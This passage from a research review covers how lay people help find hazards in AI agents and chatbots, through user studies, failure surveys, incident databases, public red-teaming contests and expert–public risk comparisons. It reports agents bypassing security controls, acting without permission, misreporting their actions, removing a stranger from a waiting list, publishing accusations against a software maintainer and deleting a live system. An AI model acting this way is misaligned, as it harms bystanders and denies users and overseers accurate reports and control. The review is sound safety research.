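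Banks then showed everyone seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly, and they identified more kinds of bad behaviour, such as acting without authority. But several concerns from the general questions, including wasted resources and overreliance, did not come up again. Examples draw attention to what they contain, so an interviewer who uses only examples will miss other concerns. The study was small, and Banks did the analysis alone.

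### Objections when the work is done correctly

Asking people what went wrong also misses behaviour they dislike in an agent that works. One of Banks's interviewees complained of having to keep Microsoft's Copilot assistant "out of my grill" because it kept appearing where it wasn't wanted, though it was presumably doing what its designers intended.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked for this kind of objection directly. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. None of the students had used a comparable agent. The tasks included drafting and sending an email to a professor, finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and checking which version of an assignment to submit.

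Students trusted the agent least with the email (3.10 on a five-point scale), and this was also where they most strongly wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). They objected when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. Students did not react the same way to the assignment check, although its stakes were higher, perhaps because they could verify the answer before anything happened.

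Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. This is plausible, but only one of the five tasks involved sending anything to anyone, so the students may instead have been reacting to emails or to professors. An experiment with several irreversible actions, some of them private, would separate these explanations.

This objection is useful for hazard analysis because the scenario called for the agent to send the email, so a developer who compared the agent's behaviour with the task would find nothing wrong. The same was true of the robot's offer in front of the friend. The students were hardly lay people, but the objection needs no technical knowledge. A question such as "Did it do anything you would have wanted to see first?" would probably elicit it.

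### Failures that users do not notice

People can only report failures they have noticed. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), researchers watched people use agents, so they could see failures the users missed. The 31 participants, all in the United States, often used chatbots but were new to agents. They are probably closer to ordinary users than the participants in the other studies in this group.

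In hour-long video calls, each participant used a commercial agent, either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, to try two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants said aloud what they thought was happening. Shome and colleagues chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and most participants completed them reasonably well.

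Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and many of its users did not notice that anything had failed. Some blamed their own computer's security settings or thought they had made a mistake. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing," and put this down to not knowing the platform. Some rated the agent favourably even though it was stuck.

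Self-blame probably keeps many failures out of surveys and forums. Someone who thinks a failure was their own fault has no reason to report it as something the agent did. Banks found a related habit among the non-experts, who often blamed the person in an invented conversation for writing a poor prompt or for not leaving. Self-blame may be more common among lay people than among programmers, who can check a log or inspect the code.

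Shome and colleagues grouped the difficulties they saw into five barriers:

- Users did not know what the agents could do. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to a website, the participant thought it was "throwing the job back at me".
- The agents assumed that users would trust them with passwords and personal choices. One participant complained that the agent had not asked how many beds the hotel room should have or what view it should offer.
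- They allowed for few ways of working together. Some people wanted to shape every slide, while others wanted only the result.
- They produced so much text about their progress that users could not find the important parts.
- They were poor at recognising when they were stuck or had reached the limits of their abilities.

Several of these problems are hazardous only when combined with something else. Not knowing what "take over" means is a nuisance for someone making slides, but it could be dangerous if the agent has stopped halfway through a payment. The study covered two products from an earlier generation, and OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT, so developers may have fixed the specific errors it found. But if users can't tell when an agent is stuck, that will probably matter more as tasks get longer.

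### Severity and experience

Mittal and colleagues also asked their 73 users to rate each failure from 1 to 5 for seriousness and for how easy it was to notice. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity (4.24), followed by exposing information (4.14). Users rated it much less serious when an agent misstated which tools it had (1.83) or asked for permission too often (1.93).

People generally thought the failures they rated as more severe were harder to notice (ρ = −0.61 across the 23 categories). These included getting around security controls, taking a serious step without asking, and falsely reporting what the agent had done. If these ratings are right, user complaints are a poor way to learn about the worst failures.

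People who had experienced a failure gave it lower severity ratings, by 0.60 points compared with people who could imagine the failure but hadn't experienced it, and by 0.84 compared with people who thought it wouldn't happen to them. They also thought failures were easier to notice and were more willing to delegate again. The survey's wording makes these differences harder to interpret, because people who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while the others rated a hypothetical one.

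A rare failure therefore looks more serious and less noticeable partly because most of the people rating it are guessing. This could explain some of the correlation, but probably not most of it. Guessing would account for only about half a point of difference in severity between a failure that nearly everyone had experienced and one that hardly anyone had, whereas the category averages ranged over 2.4 points.

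Mittal and colleagues describe experience as making a failure seem less serious. It may, since people learn how to recover, but there are other explanations. Everyone in the survey still used agents heavily, so it left out anyone who had given up after a disaster. Respondents also couldn't rate past failures they had never noticed, which makes the failures people have met look easier to spot. For example, the user who received the leaked address in the table knew that something was wrong, but the stranger who lived there had no way to find out.

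Some of the low ratings also seem inconsistent with what happened. One participant rated a failure "slightly serious" after discarding everything the agent had changed and redoing the work by hand. People who use agents all day may come to see such losses as normal. A team would probably get lower FMEA severity scores from them than from newcomers, and neither group would obviously be right.

Experience also affected the remedies people proposed. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest limiting what the agent was allowed to do, while those who had experienced it more often suggested changing its instructions or checking its work. Changing the instructions was the most common proposal overall, at 36%, even though the second most common complaint on Reddit was that agents ignore instructions. This suggests that users can report a failure reliably without knowing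 how to prevent it.

### What researchers study

Mittal and colleagues tried to find out from the research literature whether specialists neglect the failures that users meet. For each of the 23 failures, they looked for seven signs of an organised research field, such as a much-cited paper, a shared benchmark or a regular workshop. Language-model agents searched the literature and recorded 214 items, and a researcher checked 98 of them.

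The researchers then placed each failure on a four-step scale according to the existing research on it. Research on two failures did not involve language models. Research on another 11 did, but none of it studied an agent acting for a user who had expectations of it. Research of that kind was emerging for seven failures and established for three.

Research tended to be less developed on failures that more participants had encountered (ρ = −0.46, *p* = 0.03). Of the 17 people who rated idle execution, 11 had encountered it, but the search found only three papers on preventing it, none about agents working for a user. Researchers had not agreed on a name for it and used terms such as "infinite agentic loops" and "semantic livelock". By contrast, only one of 14 people had encountered an exposure of information, a subject with its own benchmarks, workshop and conference track.

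Mittal and colleagues caution that research priorities should not depend only on how often users encounter a failure. Even a rare leak of private data can seriously harm many people, whereas an idle agent mostly wastes time and money. The comparison shows that research attention does not match how often users encounter each failure, which may be justified for some failures but not others.

"Neglect" is also too strong a word for some of the gaps. Researchers have studied overconfident language models at length, and the search found 23 items on the subject, more than for any other failure. But none of this work involved agents acting for users, so it counts as undeveloped on the four-step scale. Overconfidence was also one of the failures that most participants had encountered, so it contributes to the negative correlation. A scale based on all research into the underlying problem might give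 a different result. The search also could not show any unpublished work by companies on idle agents.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in testing. It compared 487 publicly disclosed events with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent security tests. An attacker triggers the failure in every test, but 92 of the events were safety failures with no attacker. InjecAgent's designers built it to study attacks, so leaving out ordinary accidents is not a fault. But a developer who used it as a general safety test would miss the kind of failure that is common in forum posts.

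### Harm to people who never used the agent

People harmed by an agent they have never used have little reason to post on a forum for its users, so incident records are a better source for these cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which list publicly reported cases with links to news stories. From 3,754 records, it selected 695 that involved a failure in the interaction between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. Its definition of an agent is broad, and 453 of the 695 incidents involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots.

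Two researchers developed 12 failure modes from the incidents. One incident could involve several.

| Stage | Failure modes, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| While the agent is working | It goes beyond what the user asked (261); people can't tell where information came from (224) or what they are dealing with (88); they can't easily steer or stop it (81); they can't see what it is doing (38) |
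| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time (152); there is no time to step in (60); an attempt to stop it fails (42); nobody can repair the damage (42) |
| Over time | Its behaviour drifts (56); users come to depend on it (54); permissions spread beyond their original purpose (44) |

Some of the people harmed had no connection with the agent. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, it said it couldn't. In another, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's contribution. The agent then looked for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a live system while fixing a bug, and customers in mainland China lost a cloud service for about 13 hours.

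Like the daughter whom the home robot calls at work, the gym member did not give the agent a task. MANDATE is about the expectations of the person who did, so it leaves out both of their objections. The agent's user may not even know that anyone else was affected, so a developer who wants to hear about such harms has to ask people other than customers.

The two taxonomies also differ in ways that reflect their sources. Termination and resource failures make up 29% of the Reddit instances, but none of Wang and colleagues' 12 modes covers agents that waste time or money, presumably because newspapers rarely report such failures. Emotional and practical dependence is one of the 12 modes but is missing from MANDATE. People who are becoming dependent on a chatbot are unlikely to describe this on a programming forum as a badly performed task.

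Incident databases also miss a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared 20 records with "agent" in the title from one database with 16 from the other and found only six incidents in both. The capture-recapture formula would give a total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, of which the databases had 30 between them. The true number is probably much higher, because both rely on public reports, and an embarrassing offer in someone's living room would probably never be reported publicly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases omit incidents the media do not cover and contain too many about large, English-speaking companies.

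Existing records leave out much of what a hazard analyst needs. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases lack the agent's activity logs and details of the system and its tools. An analyst can learn that an agent deleted a database but often not which command it misunderstood. Developers may have this information, but outsiders can't check it unless developers share it.

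Kumar and colleagues' registry does record more about how each agent failed, including its tools and degree of autonomy, but nobody can use it to calculate how often agents fail. Real harm occurred in 38% of its records, but this figure mostly reflects where the records came from. Only five of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 other records. The registry also doesn't count the times agents worked without incident.

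A company that runs an agent could produce such a count, because it knows how many tasks the agent has carried out. It could ask a random sample of users about a recent task, describe several known failures to them, and check their answers against the logs. For a home robot, the company would also need to ask visitors and relatives.

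## Lay people as hands-on testers

People in a workshop might predict that a home robot could embarrass its owner, while testers use the system and try to make that happen. They record what they find, for example in a screenshot or transcript, so other people can see what the system did and try to repeat it. These records can show that the system is capable of the behaviour, which workshops and stories can't, but they don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether anyone would mind.

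Testers can look for failures before anybody is hurt, unlike people who report failures from daily life. AI developers call this red teaming, after military and security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Specialists do much of it, but universities and public bodies have opened some tests to other people. Most of the evidence from these tests is about chatbots' responses, with very little about agents' actions.

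### The Bias-a-Thon

Penn State University ran a three-week contest called the Bias-a-Thon in October and November 2023. Anyone who studied or worked there could enter by getting a publicly available AI tool to give a biased answer. Guo, Venkit and colleagues report in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* that 52 people submitted 75 valid prompts, each with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias. The entries covered eight AI tools, though about three-quarters used ChatGPT. The organisers chose the winners by combining votes on the contest's online channel with the judgement of an expert panel.

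A screenshot shows only one answer, and chatbots answer the same question differently at different times. Guo and colleagues therefore set aside nine entries, for low quality among other reasons, and ran the other 66 repeatedly on nine language models. They counted 53 as reproducible. Eight of the nine models came out after the contest, so the records let the researchers check systems that hadn't existed when the entrants found the biases. The 53 entries fell into eight kinds:

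| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Gender | Assuming that an engineer is a man |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | Assuming that Black or Muslim people are criminals |
| Age | Preferring younger job applicants |
| Disability | Not assuming that a chief executive could be disabled |
| Language | Giving speakers of a dialect smaller homes |
| History | Justifying wars that Western countries started |
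| Culture | Describing a Harvard graduate more favourably than graduates of other well-regarded universities |
| Politics | Favouring a Democratic candidate over a Republican |

The test for reproducibility was lenient. For 31 of the entries, a single biased answer from any model was enough to pass. The researchers rewrote the other 35 as choices between two options, and an entry passed if at least one model chose the same option in more than 70% of its 20 runs. If all nine models had chosen at random every time, about a third of these 35 entries would still have passed, so some of the 53 entries that passed may be noise.

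Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* quotes Amulya Yadav, the contest's organiser, as saying the contest revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". Yadav's example is the winning entry, in which models judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones more employable. A developer working from a list of legally protected groups could easily miss these biases. But Guo and colleagues write that the reproducible biases concerned areas such as jobs and crime, where researchers had reported bias for years. Nobody checked the entries against a comparison list, so we don't know how many were new.

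Penn State also reports that everyday users' approaches were as effective as experts' technical ones, but the evidence for this is limited. Guo and colleagues compared the kinds of approach entrants described with those in the expert literature. Some overlapped, while others drew on entrants' knowledge of a subject or of social inequality. The researchers did not run experts' prompts on the same models, and entrants submitted only the attempts that worked, so the study has no success rates to compare. The contest does show that plain questions can expose bias, which matters because most people use chatbots this way.

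Many of the entrants were probably not lay people in the sense used here. All had a degree, were studying for one or worked at a university, and six of the nine the researchers interviewed came from computing or closely related fields.

### Testers with lived experience

In South Korea, people who attended universities outside Seoul face prejudice when they look for work and when they date. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 such people to try to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about their group. Each participant chose a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and spent 45 minutes on the task. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

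Participants also marked which parts of an answer were harmful. The most common problem, found 35 times, was an assumption that regional universities were inferior or Seoul's were superior. One answer said school pupils see students at top Seoul universities as "successful seniors". The answer contains no insults, so a filter for abusive language would presumably miss it.

In 27 cases, a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, and sometimes advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently judged this harmful because it turned a social problem into a personal one. Someone who had never lost a job to such discrimination might find the advice sensible.

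Participants also took realistic situations from their own experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and built a test around such a family. Others drew on job interviews, blind dates and meals with relatives.

Some finds are more useful to a developer than others. Participants often asked directly for prejudiced remarks, and a chatbot that complies may never make such remarks to an ordinary user. But in 17 cases a chatbot added a prejudice the participant had not mentioned, and in 11 it offered to make its answer more discriminatory. These cases are stronger evidence of a fault because the participants had not asked for this behavior.

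The study had no group of outsiders doing the same task, and nobody else checked the participants' ratings. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This suggests that lived experience changes what people recognise as harm, but not that it helps them find more of it.

### What the work cost the testers

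Kim and colleagues measured participants' feelings before and after the task. Distress and negative emotions rose (Cohen's *d* of about 1.0, conventionally considered a large effect). Participants also became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a sense that their future might turn out badly. Participants knew that chatbots learn from text written by large numbers of people, which made the insults harder to dismiss. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

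Most testers were willing to take part again, and fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. Many were proud when an attempt succeeded, even though the answer hurt them, and felt that their work could protect other people from the same treatment.

These results come from an unusually careful study. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress during the session and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. They also offered a breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. A public contest without these precautions could harm participants more. However, excluding the people at greatest risk may also exclude those who know most about the harm.

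The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from reading insults about oneself rather than insults in general. The researchers also did not follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted. As one remedy, they propose counting a good answer from the chatbot as an achievement too, so that testers don't succeed only when it demeans them.

The home robot could put its owner in a similar position. To test whether it offers a call in front of visitors, the man might have to invite a friend and let the robot reveal that he is lonely. If an actor played the friend, the man would be spared most of the embarrassment.

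### What professional tests leave out

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews reflect academic testing more than testing at large AI companies. The researchers conclude that this kind of testing tends to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

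Whether an answer is harmful can depend on context. One interviewee struggled to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Another had helped build a test about stigma. His team collected stigmas by asking people and reading research, but kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. The team would probably have left out a prejudice against Korean regional universities.

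Of the 22, 19 tested single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and assesses one reply. The Korean participants' attempts averaged nearly seven turns, and the longest ran to 26. Longer tests can reveal answers that get worse as a conversation goes on. Professionals could write longer tests on their own, so the lack of them is a weaker reason to involve lay people.

The interviewees also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking how it might differ for a child or an older person. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Ten reused existing collections of prompts, which usually meant accepting somebody else's categories of harm. One complained that a collection with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same ones in different words.

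People with lived experience can supply context and a user's perspective that tests would otherwise lack, but researchers can easily remove both later. Guo and colleagues, for example, turned contest entries into choices between two options, which made the answers easier to count but lost some of the situation that the entrant had described.

### Influence or free labour

The public can help to test AI without having any say over it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They mainly object that these events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built, but not shape systems still in development. The man could show that the robot makes its offer in front of a friend, but his objection to having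 a camera in the living room at all would come too late.

Singh and colleagues still value the events, partly because they teach people how AI fails. They want red teaming to also examine how an organisation builds a model and the conditions in which people will use it.

A blunter criticism is that companies get free labour. Volunteers make a product safer, but the company keeps the benefit and they have no control over what it does next. The Bias-a-Thon had four prizes worth $2,500 in total, so at least 48 of its 52 entrants won nothing, although it was run by a university, not an AI company. Kim and colleagues paid testers $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Paying testers meets the objection about free labour but doesn't give them influence. Neither project obliged the chatbots' developers to act on what people found.

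Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, are more optimistic. They argue that public bodies should run these tests with developers, because this would serve the public interest and help smaller companies that can't afford their own red teams. Several of them helped organise the three exercises they describe, so they are not neutral judges of how well the exercises worked.

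The first was an online contest in autumn 2024 that enrolled 457 people. Any adult living in the United States could join, but the organisers also specifically invited AI researchers and security professionals, among others. They chose the team for a second exercise, on office software, from the 30 highest scorers. Choosing by score favours skilled attackers over people who know a particular setting, so a care worker who had noticed one important problem might not have scored well enough to be invited. The testers did assess whether an official list of AI risks was useful for the job, which gave them a small say in what counts as a risk. But they could only test products whose owners had applied to take part.

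In the third exercise, led by Singapore's media and technology regulator, participants looked for cultural bias across nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced data for new tests, and that Singapore's government is following up the problems found. This is the best sign of influence in the three cases, though that influence depends on a government choosing to act. Organisers of future events could make influence easier to judge by publishing what the developer changed in response to each problem, and why it left anything unchanged.

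### Field tests, and agents that act

The online contest was part of a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application planned meals, planned travel or gave information about television series without spoilers. The programme tested them with prewritten prompts, red teaming and field testing, in which people use an application for an ordinary purpose.

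NIST (2025) told field testers to chat until they had the information they needed, after which they filled in a questionnaire. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, and NIST asked them in their questionnaire whether they had found any harm outside the scenario. The topics stood in for more serious ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. Using stand-ins spares testers the distress that the Korean participants felt, but gives them less chance to use what they know from their own lives.

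Professional reviewers assessed the conversations, and NIST combined their answers with the testers' own. In these example results, the maximum score is 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application doesn't do its job. Each column covers a different application, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Test and judge | Television | Travel | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten prompts, judged by reviewers | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.30 |
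| Field test, judged by reviewers | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.56 |
| Field test, judged by the testers | 5.00 | 1.67 | 2.03 |

Field testers were more satisfied than the reviewers with the travel and meal planners. This is unsurprising because users often miss failures, but the two groups also answered different questions. Field testers gave the television application the best possible score for avoiding spoilers but only middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, weaknesses that a tester looking only for broken rules would have missed.

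Even with a full transcript, reviewers can struggle to tell whether an application broke its rules. Before NIST reconciled their judgements, reviewers answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

NIST intends field testing to show what people encounter in regular use, and for whom the effects are good or bad. Those are the right questions about agents too, but every application in the pilot was a chatbot. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations, which other organisations could try to adapt.

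The closest evidence on agents comes from the studies of newcomers using Manus and Operator and of students using OpenClaw. However, the researchers gave participants ordinary tasks and did not ask them to look for hazards.

Testing an agent takes more preparation than testing a chatbot. A tester can ignore a chatbot's bad answer but can't take back an email that an agent has sent to a real professor, so the organisers need to provide test accounts and people to play the recipients. They also need to record the agent's actions and the state of its surroundings, because the same instruction can have a different result when the inbox or the room has changed. A field test of the home robot would need to last weeks, since the man's daughter won't start counting calls as visits after one afternoon.

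## Where experts and the public disagree, and what deliberation changes

After a group lists a system's hazards, it has to decide which matter most. Lay people and experts often rank the same hazards differently, and a developer may attribute this to the lay people's ignorance. Most surveys comparing the two groups cover AI in general rather than agents, but they give a fairly good idea of what else could explain the disagreement.

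### What people mean by risk

In psychometric research on risk, people rate many hazards on numerical scales, and researchers look for what predicts the ratings. The American psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues did much of the early work in the 1970s. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked experts and three lay groups to compare the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The lay groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a community-service club. Everyone gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scaled the others against it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

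The students and League members ranked nuclear power first, while the club members ranked it eighth. The experts rated it much less risky than the lay groups did, but rated surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier. Slovic and colleagues found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings correlated so closely with these estimates that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Lay people's ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

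Fear of disasters explained part of the difference. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas an official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. But disasters mattered little for most of the other items.

The researchers therefore asked all four groups to rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Lay people gave higher risk ratings to things they dreaded and to things likely to kill if they went wrong. These two qualities and people's own estimates of deaths together predicted the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

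Lack of control tended to go together with other unwelcome qualities. People usually thought they understood and could control the risks they took voluntarily, while they saw nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and uncontrollable. A count of annual deaths leaves out these qualities, and it is reasonable to care about them. The man with the home robot might mind an offer he can't switch off more than one he can, even if both embarrass him equally often.

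The experts rated the nine qualities much as the lay groups did. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded and hard to control, but didn't count this towards its risk. More information about reactors might have lowered the lay groups' estimates of deaths, but the groups could still have disagreed with the experts about what belongs in a risk rating.

According to the knowledge deficit model, the public would agree with experts if it knew as much as they do. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites contrary evidence from Lee and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI riskier. It also cites research that links familiarity with AI to greater trust. That link could mean that knowledge reassures people, or that people who already like a technology are more likely to study it. *Perception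 of risk* (Slovic, 1987) starts from the more practical point that well-meant safety policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about risk.

### Comparisons of experts and the public on AI

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom also lived in Germany, about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value (whether the development would be good or bad). Scores run from −100 to 100, and each cell in the table below gives the experts' average and then the public's.

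| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | −4 / −20 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 / 26 | 18 / 40 | −48 / −44 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 / −18 | −13 / 15 | −9 / −28 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
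| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

On average, the experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, by 12 to 21 points on a 200-point scale. These gaps are small compared with the variation within each group. The two groups also largely agreed on which developments would be better or worse than others (*r* = 0.86). However, the experts disliked the idea of an AI that knows everything about them even more than the public did. Results for single statements are imprecise because only about 25 experts rated each one.

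Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much people's ratings of risk and benefit contributed to their overall judgement of AI. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public (weights of 0.70 and −0.36) and about three times as much for the experts (0.62 and −0.20). Because the sample of experts was so small, the true ratio for experts could plausibly be anywhere from two to eight. The public probably gives risk more weight than experts do, but the two groups' weights for benefit are too close to tell apart.

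Lay people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (*r* = −0.64), and this link was weaker among experts (*r* = −0.30). Many lay answers may therefore have reflected a general liking or dislike of AI. The median participant finished the survey in under ten minutes, which left little time to form more specific judgments.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares how 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts rated 18 risks to whole societies, such as terrorists using AI weapons or civilisation collapsing. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI development. But both groups thought the most extreme risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones and would do more damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't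 tell whether the experts were complacent, perhaps because they might be causing some of the risks, or the voters were alarmed by vivid examples. The 120 experts were recruited from 8,000 who were emailed, so those who answered may also have been unusual.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, is a much larger comparison, based on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 57% were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people, compared with 37% of the experts. The two groups were about equally worried about bias and inaccurate information, and just over half of each wanted more control over how AI is used in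 their own lives.

Part of the gap in such surveys may arise because the experts are mostly men. Men made up 93 of Brauner and colleagues' 119 experts and 99 of the 120 in the voter study. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. But even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public (22%), so gender can't explain the whole difference.

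The more recent *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism than Pew did in both groups, with 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewing AI's long-term impact favourably. The two studies surveyed different people, so the lower figures don't establish that opinion has shifted. Practitioners were still more optimistic than the public on almost every question.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If they had all chosen at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. A lay group that disagrees with the experts' average may therefore still agree with many experts.

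### Four kinds of disagreement

Experts and the public can rate a risk differently because they have different facts, are exposed to the hazard differently, hold different values or read the question differently. An analyst needs to know which of these explains the gap, because they have very different remedies.

Experts and the public disagree about loneliness mainly on the facts. They disliked the prospect about equally, but the public thought it likely and the experts didn't. Experts are sometimes the more pessimistic side. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. When a disagreement is about facts, the analyst should look for evidence and, if there is none, try to collect some. If the robot's developers and the man disagree about whether his daughter will visit less once the calls begin, a trial lasting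 several months could help to settle it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest examining a risk's causes when people disagree about its likelihood, and its chain of effects when they disagree about the damage.

People can also give different ratings because the same system affects them differently. Pew found that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since an AI researcher and a cashier have different prospects. The analyst should record who faces each hazard and keep a separate rating for each group. An engineer loses nothing when the robot calls the daughter at work, so the engineer's low rating is weak evidence of how much the interruption matters to her. Past experience also complicates comparisons, because frequent users of agents gave lower severity ratings to failures they had already experienced.

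The disagreement over the statement about jobs looks more like a difference in values. The experts thought AI was somewhat more likely to destroy many jobs, and both groups rated the personal risk about the same. Yet the experts' overall judgement was roughly neutral, while the public's was clearly negative. Part of this gap could still be about facts, if the experts expected new jobs to replace the old ones. More data won't remove any difference in values that remains. The analyst should record it as a value conflict, set out who would lose what under each option, and pass it to someone with the authority to choose. That person should hear from the people who would lose out.

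The experts' ratings for "destroys humanity" suggest that people read the word "risk" in different ways. The experts gave it a personal risk of 31, compared with 74 for an AI that knows everything about them. They can't have thought extinction was the milder outcome, because they gave it an overall value of −81. Many probably gave a low risk rating because they thought extinction very unlikely, while others may have rated how bad it would be. The public also answered in German and the experts in English, which could have added to the differences. The remedy is to ask again, with separate questions about how likely something is and how bad it would be, and to find out what people had in mind. For the hazard "contacts the wrong person", an engineer may imagine a misdialled number, while the man imagines the agent contacting his daughter on an evening when he would rather have talked to his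 sister.

Ratings alone often can't show which kind of disagreement there is. Brauner and colleagues didn't ask people for their reasons, so the explanations given here for their results are partly guesses. In a workshop, a facilitator can ask the people who gave the highest and lowest ratings to explain them.

Averaging the ratings is quicker and can be sensible when people are forecasting the same thing from different evidence, but in most other cases it hides information the analyst needs. Suppose six engineers and two older people who live with the robot do an FMEA together. They agree on 6 for how often the robot makes its offer in front of visitors and 5 for how hard this is to detect. The engineers rate the severity at 2 and the residents rate it at 9. The average severity is 3.75, which gives a risk priority number of about 113, and the radiotherapy team described earlier would have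 treated that as low risk. The residents' severity rating gives 270, which that team would have had to reduce. Inviting two more engineers would lower the average again, even though nothing about the robot or the residents would have changed.

### How views change after deliberation

If lack of information caused most of the disagreement, people's views should change once they learn more. Deliberative Polling tests this. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public and give participants briefing materials with arguments for and against several proposals. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts, and then take the survey again.

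Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several such events with Meta. After one on chatbots, the lab reported that the views of users and non-users had generally moved closer together (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. A control group of another 1,033 people answered both surveys without deliberating (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the event from changes that would have happened anyway, but it does not separate the effect of the discussions from that of the briefing.

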